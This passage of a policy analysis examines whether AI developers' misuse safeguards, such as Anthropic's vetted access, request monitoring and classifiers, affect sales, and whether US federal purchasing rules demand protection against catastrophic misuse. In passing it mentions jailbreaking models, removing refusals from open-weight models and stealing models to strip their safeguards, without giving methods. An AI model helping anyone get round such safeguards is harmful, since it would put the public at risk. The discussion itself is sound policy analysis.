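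Some of the customers who most need a model's advanced abilities do work that resembles an attack. A security company tests its clients' defences by trying to break in, and a vaccine researcher has to ask how a virus infects cells. Anthropic offers these customers models with fewer restrictions if it can verify who they are. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another, developed with the US government, for the life sciences. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations and said it was working with the government to extend access abroad.

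Some organisations apply for access and submit to vetting to get a model that refuses less, which shows that false positives hinder their work. Accepting extra work for fewer refusals is nearly the opposite of paying for protection. But these organisations may not want the public to have the same model. A security company has good reason to want criminals kept off Mythos while its own staff use it, since criminals attack its clients.

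Vetted access is itself a safeguard, and the sensible one for this market, because it gives legitimate specialists what they need without removing the model's restrictions for everyone. Anthropic can also sell the model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to search a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs, so the customer benefits from the unrestricted abilities but can't use them against anyone else.

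### Chinese models in Microsoft's catalogue

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company's employees may not use DeepSeek's app because of Chinese propaganda and the risk to data, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Microsoft also kept the app out of its store. Neither of Smith's reasons was the model's tendency to answer harmful requests.

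GitHub, however, offers DeepSeek's models to its customers. Like Victoria's exemption for local copies, this fits a worry about data much better than a worry about misuse, because hosting a model can make it available to far more people than a company's own staff.

GitHub did place one restriction on DeepSeek. In July 2026 it announced that most new models would become available automatically to business customers who hadn't chosen otherwise. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) lists two exceptions, which stay off until an administrator turns them on: open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Fable 5. GitHub kept both exceptions when it began enforcing the policy in August, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026).

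Fable 5 was therefore off by default, like DeepSeek, although Fable 5 had some of the heaviest safeguards on the market and DeepSeek had some of the weakest. Fable 5 was off because it stored requests as a safeguard, and another model from the same developer that didn't store them could be on from the start. GitHub's notices don't give a safety reason for leaving open-weight models off. Customers may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to use them, for legal reasons or because of where the models come from.

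Defaults matter because many administrators never change them. But this restriction is mild, since any company that wanted DeepSeek could turn it on in its settings. GitHub's policy also gives DeepSeek no reason to improve its safeguards, because an open-weight model that refused every dangerous request would still be off by default.

### Did caution build Anthropic's revenue?

Anthropic's run rate grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, if the reported figures are right. Cautious companies may have taken its care over misuse as a sign that it is careful in general, as the argument that safety sells would predict. This probably had at least some effect on the growth. Companies in regulated industries helped design EFS instead of buying from another supplier, which shows that many of them want to work with Anthropic.

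The timing weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic's strictest safeguards. Fable 5 was on sale for only about five weeks of those seven months. The rest of the time, customers were buying Claude models that had narrower safety margins and allowed zero data retention. Those models also had safeguards, but they were much less demanding for customers.

The size of the growth also suggests that most of it came from heavier use rather than from new customers choosing Anthropic. In a16z's survey, 44% of large companies already used its models in production. Even if every remaining company had signed up, the number of customers in that group would have grown by a factor of only

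$$\frac{100}{44} \approx 2.3$$

The average customer would still have had to spend about three times as much to produce a sevenfold increase. This estimate is rough because it assumes that large companies' share of Anthropic's revenue stayed the same, and it leaves out smaller companies and individuals. But a company triples its spending on a model because it has found more work for the model to do, not because the model refuses dangerous requests well.

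Coding is the most likely source of that work. PYMNTS called it the first use of AI where businesses saw a clear return, and reported that developers kept choosing the newest leading models even as older ones became cheaper, as buyers do when they care most about ability. AI agents that write software can also run for hours on one task, which uses far more of a supplier's capacity than answering questions does. Anthropic says its September price cut would save typical customers about 25% and those with heavy agentic workloads up to 45%, which suggests that agentic work involves a lot of repeated processing.

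Anthropic probably grew mostly because of its models' coding ability, and partly because of its good relations with large companies. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate coding's share of the growth, because customers who care about safety and customers who want the best coding model often buy the same product. Anthropic's success is evidence that strong safeguards don't have to ruin a business with an excellent model, but a company with a mediocre model might lose its customers if it imposed the same restrictions.

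### How to isolate the effect of safeguards

It is hard to tell from Fable's return in July how customers responded to stricter safeguards. Anthropic brought back the same model with a stricter classifier, but customers had just gone 19 days without it, and many subscribers had to start paying for usage credits after 7 July. Any fall in use could have come from the classifier, the new charges or fear of another shutdown. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) quotes Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, who warned that a leading model "can now go dark on a government's word". He advised businesses to plan for a second model from a spare supplier, rather than to look for a supplier with better safeguards.

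September is no better, because Anthropic improved the model, cut the price and loosened the safeguards all at once. The change to the biology safeguards is more useful. Anthropic also applied it to the older Fable 5, whose abilities had not changed, and it should have mattered far more to healthcare companies than to, say, logistics companies. A researcher with access to sales data could compare the two groups:

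$$\text{effect} = (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

$H$ is average spending on Fable 5 by healthcare companies, and $L$ is the same for logistics companies. In an invented example, if healthcare spending rose from $100 to $112 and logistics spending from $100 to $105, the change in safeguards would account for about $7 of the healthcare increase. Subtracting the logistics companies' growth removes whatever affected both groups, such as general enthusiasm for AI.

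That would measure how much customers dislike false positives. To measure how much they value protection, researchers need to compare suppliers that differ only in protection. They could repeat Zou's consumer experiment with purchasing managers, adding the false positive rate and the attack success rate on requests for help with weapons. They should also check whether the managers' companies ask real suppliers for attack success rates before signing contracts.

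GitHub could collect better evidence than any survey. Its customers choose among rival developers' models from a single menu, so they can switch in seconds without a new contract. If a respected tester published a bad result for one of those models while its price and abilities stayed the same, GitHub's records would show how many companies turned it off. The results would be clearest for a model with a close substitute. In September, GitHub offered approved companies the use of Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the end of the year, after which they would have to accept EFS (GitHub, 2026). Comparing their use of the model before and after that deadline would help show whether companies object to misuse monitoring itself or only objected to Anthropic holding the data.

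## Do government purchasing rules ask for protection against catastrophic misuse?

Standing rules are a better guide to what a government wants from its AI suppliers than a single contract, which politics or haste can distort, as xAI's return to GSA's list suggests. The main US federal rules call for privacy, control over the government's data, American products and political neutrality, but they do not require a supplier to show that its model refuses to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Other governments, and states such as California, write their own purchasing rules and may ask for more.

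### What federal agencies must ask of suppliers

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued three memos on AI in 2025. On 3 April, it released *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which covers how they buy it. In December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added terms on political neutrality for large language models.

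| Subject | Use memo | Purchasing memo | Neutrality memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Assess the effects of high-impact uses | Contract terms required | No requirement |
| Security | Monitor high-impact uses | Official approval before a system goes live | No requirement |
| Country of origin | Prefer American AI | Prefer American AI | Agency may ask about training done abroad |
| Political neutrality | No requirement | No requirement | Contract terms required |
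| Permitted uses | Agency sets a policy for its own staff | No requirement | Supplier hands over its acceptable use policy |
| Protection against misuse | Named as a source of risk, with no specific duty | No requirement | Agency may ask what safety filters block |
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | None required | None required | None required |

The purchasing memo requires agencies to test products before buying them, as far as practicable, and to keep testing afterwards. But the test data should resemble what the system will handle in daily use. If one in 100,000 staff requests were dangerous (an invented figure), a test on 1,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of including any, so a model with no misuse safeguards would nearly always pass. Such a test is a good way to check whether a tool does its job, but testing for misuse requires asking dangerous questions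 on purpose.

One of the purchasing memo's other provisions could count against strong safeguards. It lets suppliers collect and keep an agency's data only when this is "reasonably necessary" for the contract. A developer that stores every request for 30 days to look for attacks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would have to argue that this serves the agency. It might succeed, since an agency wants to know about stolen logins.

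The memo also suggests practices that agencies could reward when they compare bids, mostly to avoid dependence on one supplier. One is offering AI models under an open-source licence, so a bidder could gain credit for releasing a model that anyone can alter to remove its refusals. The list also includes clear documentation and fair pricing, but not resistance to jailbreaks.

An agency could still choose to score misuse protection. Suppliers must provide a model card or a similar document, which often describes the risks the developer found and what it did about them. A footnote in the neutrality memo allows agencies to use such disclosures more broadly to judge offers, if they include relevant criteria when they invite bids. An agency could ask each bidder for its attack success rate on requests for help with weapons and give more points for a lower rate. Some agency may have done this, since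 each one writes its own criteria, but OMB's rules don't require or suggest it.

### Why an ordinary chatbot can avoid the strictest checks

The use memo's strictest checks apply to "high-impact" AI. Agencies apply that label to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health, safety or access to public services. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

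For high-impact uses of AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its staff, keep humans in charge, let affected people appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. If it can't comply, it must stop using the AI for that purpose. But the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, and small, temporary pilot projects are exempt.

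Whether the checks apply depends on how an agency uses a model, so it makes no difference how the model would answer a question about nerve gas. Suppose a housing agency buys a general chatbot. Using it to shorten letters doesn't trigger the checks. Relying on it to decide which families qualify for public housing does, even if an official signs off on each decision. An employee who asks it to summarise an application and then reads the whole file probably doesn't trigger them, because the summary isn't a principal basis for her decision.

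One of the 15 categories covers the government's own work involving the "transport, safety, design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents", such as a laboratory's use of AI to decide how to store a pathogen. Although this category sounds closer to catastrophic misuse, the checks would mainly address whether the laboratory could trust the AI's advice, not whether the same model would help a stranger grow the pathogen at home.

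The use memo also lists things that can create risk, including outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions", which describes misuse well. An official could cite this item as a reason to test whether a chatbot would help someone with weapons. However, the memo sets no test or threshold for it, and defines the relevant risks as those of decisions or actions that AI informs or carries out. An official could therefore follow the rules without considering weapons.

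OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 Biden administration memo that the use memo replaced, also dealt with the risks of relying on AI for agency decisions. It had separate categories for uses that affect safety and uses that affect rights.

There is a reasonable case for writing the rules this way. Few civil servants are likely to misuse a chatbot at work, while a faulty system could wrongly deny thousands of people a benefit. An agency therefore protects more people by checking its benefits software than by testing whether its letter-writing tool would give out information about anthrax. But the rules don't cover what the supplier sells to other customers, who are the most likely source of catastrophic misuse.

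### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The neutrality memo, by contrast, applies to every large language model an agency buys, "regardless of the manner" in which the agency uses it, so even the chatbot that shortens letters has to comply. Its two principles come from President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

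Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The contract should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The three memos contain no comparable penalty for a supplier whose model helps people plan attacks.

An agency that wants more detail may ask what kinds of output a model's safety filters restrict. Officials could learn a good deal about misuse safeguards from the answer, but the memo limits such questions to matters relevant to neutrality and truthfulness, and treats filters as a possible source of bias. The same list includes red teaming, also as a way to find bias.

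Even these terms rely heavily on suppliers' own accounts. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend an existing contract before they use an option to extend it, but need to do so earlier only where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

Still, the memo shows that the government is willing to use its purchasing power to influence how developers build models. The government could have written a similar clause about help with weapons. But it was buying in its own interest, much as a company would, and neutrality was a more natural demand because it affects the answers that officials themselves receive.

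The Pentagon has also adopted the neutrality rules, although OMB only encouraged their use for national security systems. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 with templates for setting requirements, inviting bids and writing contracts. Compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk. The Pentagon's other standing demand is for "all lawful use" terms. Neither demand gives suppliers a reason to make their public models harder to misuse.

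GSA has written its own terms for AI purchases. In July, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that contractors preferred the latest draft to earlier ones but wanted more changes. They had until 3 August to comment. GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set 19 October as the starting date, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). These terms are separate from OMB's memos and could require protections that the memos don't.

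### Did the rules oblige agencies to suspend Grok?

*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, which Branch wrote soon after the scandal over Grok's sexual images, argued that federal agencies had a duty to stop using Grok until they had completed a full safety review. He wrote that OMB's guidance requires agencies to reassess an AI system when new evidence appears and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risks enough. He pointed to the images, the earlier warnings to the White House and xAI's incomplete fixes. Branch described suspension as ordinary risk management that would need no new law and would not presume wrongdoing.

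He is right that agencies could have suspended Grok, but the text gives less support to his claim that they had to. Under the use memo, agencies must "cease the use of the AI" when proper mitigation is impossible, but that requirement appears in a paragraph about high-impact AI. An agency that used Grok only to draft letters had no such duty. The memo also excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so it probably doesn't cover the Pentagon's classified use of Grok.

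Branch also wrote that a system doesn't meet procurement standards unless its developer has shown robust, publicly verifiable safety testing. Neither of the April memos sets that standard. Under the purchasing memo, agencies should be able to test a product themselves, and to get enough detail to check the results when the supplier does the testing, but they don't have to publish those results. The memo's contract terms apply only to purchases for which the government invited bids on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. GSA announced its Grok agreement on 25 September, so the terms probably don't apply to it unless GSA extends it.

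Branch's best example comes from the Energy Department. In February 2026 he reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety, was piloting Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The department's inventory listed pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". Both are minimum practices for high-impact AI, so officials may have considered this use high-impact.

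That is still not a clear violation. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and a small, certified pilot would have been exempt. But the memo would have required the laboratory to stop using Grok for high-impact work after that date if the checks were unfinished and it had no waiver or exemption. Branch's argument is therefore much stronger for stopping particular uses of Grok than for suspending it across the government.

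Another part of the use memo could support a broader argument. It requires every agency to develop a generative AI policy, covering ordinary chatbots, with "adequate safeguards" against "undue risk". The rules set no threshold for adequacy, so officials would have to decide what is adequate. Branch rejects the objection that all language models have flaws, because other models' flaws don't excuse Grok's. That is fair, but comparing Grok with its competitors is one of the few ways an official could judge its safeguards without a threshold.

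GSA said it had followed its established procedures with xAI. That could easily be true, since those procedures may never have required a check on what Grok does for the public. Even if Branch had won the argument, Grok would have lost its federal users over sexual images. A developer could stop its model from producing such images without making it any less helpful to someone planning a biological attack.

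### The June 2026 order on advanced models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to addressing catastrophic misuse, because it covers models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most advanced models can give the government access up to 30 days before wider release, though an earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the arrangement as a voluntary framework, which agencies had to design by 1 August. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which penalizes attackers but not the developers whose models helped them.

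The order prohibits creating a mandatory licence or approval for AI models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, which gave developers reason to doubt how voluntary cooperation would be.

Purchasing could add to that pressure. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warned that companies with government contracts might have to take part as "an unofficial requirement". If agencies started to favour developers who submit their models for review, the order would become a purchasing rule in practice. But it would reward developers for giving officials early access, which a developer with weak safeguards can do as easily as a careful one. The reward would depend on safeguards only if agencies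 also considered what the reviewers found.

Other buyers, such as banks and state governments, may learn too little from these reviews to avoid poorly protected models. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that the memorandum emphasises security, reliability and human oversight. The memorandum also directs agencies to guard advanced models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This would make it harder for a hostile state to steal a model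 and remove its safeguards, but would not stop a criminal from jailbreaking a model through an ordinary account.
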